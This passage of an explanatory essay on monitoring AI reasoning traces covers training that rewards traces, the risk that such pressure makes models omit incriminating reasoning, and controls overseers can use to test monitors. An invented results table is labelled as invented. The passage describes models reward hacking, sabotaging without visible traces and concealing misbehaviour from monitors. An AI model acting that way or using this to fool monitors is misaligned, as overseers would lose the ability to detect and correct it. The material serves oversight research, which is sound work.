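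The paper proposes two ways to train models to write better traces. One rewards the model when a monitor reading its trace reaches the right verdict, which requires a correct label for each training case. The other needs no labels and rewards traces that share more information with the output. In the environments tested, these methods made monitoring more accurate and helped limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

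Both methods train the trace directly. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries not to put strong pressure on traces, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such pressure could make traces less faithful. The danger is clearest when developers penalise traces that look bad, because a model can avoid the penalty by omitting the incriminating part. A reward for correct verdicts gives the model no reason to omit it in training, but the model may still learn to be open only about the kinds of misbehaviour that the training covered.

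Korbak and colleagues don't want to rule out all training on traces, because some forms might make models much safer while reducing monitorability only slightly. They suggest that developers weigh the two effects. If monitorability deteriorates during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

### Checks an overseer can borrow from ablations

The controls used in ablations can also help an overseer decide how much to trust a trace. The most important is a no-trace baseline for the behaviour of concern. For an agent that repairs programs, it is more useful to test safely whether it could carry out the sabotage without a trace than to measure how well it repairs programs without one. If it could carry out the sabotage, a clean trace is weak evidence that it isn't doing so. The test should include filler as well as an immediate answer, because some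 models do better with filler. It also has to be repeated for each new model, as the difference between Astra and its predecessors shows.

The monitor needs a baseline too. It may be getting most of its information from the agent's actions, in which case the trace adds little. One way to find out is to run the monitor with the actions alone, with the real trace, and with a trace from a different task. Here are some invented results:

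| What the monitor sees | Misbehaviour caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 60 |
| Actions and a trace from another task | 75 |
| Actions and the real trace | 80 |

The real trace seems to add 20 points, but an irrelevant one adds 15, so only a quarter of the improvement depends on what the trace contains. The rest might come from the longer prompt making the monitor more suspicious, so the overseer should also check how many harmless cases the monitor flags. If the irrelevant trace instead lowered the score below the no-trace score of 60, it would be confusing the monitor and wouldn't be a neutral control.

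Some models copied the last line of a solution even when the steps contradicted it. A monitor could similarly accept a trace's closing sentence, such as "All tests pass, with no changes to the test files", even when the rest of the trace contradicts it. Removing or reversing only that sentence would show how much the monitor's verdict depends on it. The monitor's instructions should stay the same across these versions, because telling a checker to look for errors made it much more likely to change its verdict.

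Finally, a monitor should be tested on problems unlike those the agent trained on. In the school maths experiment, invalid traces were much more common on problems longer than those in training, even though the model had not been rewarded for hiding anything. Good results from a monitor on the shorter problems would not have revealed this change. An overseer therefore needs to know how far an agent's real work goes beyond the tasks used to test the monitor.
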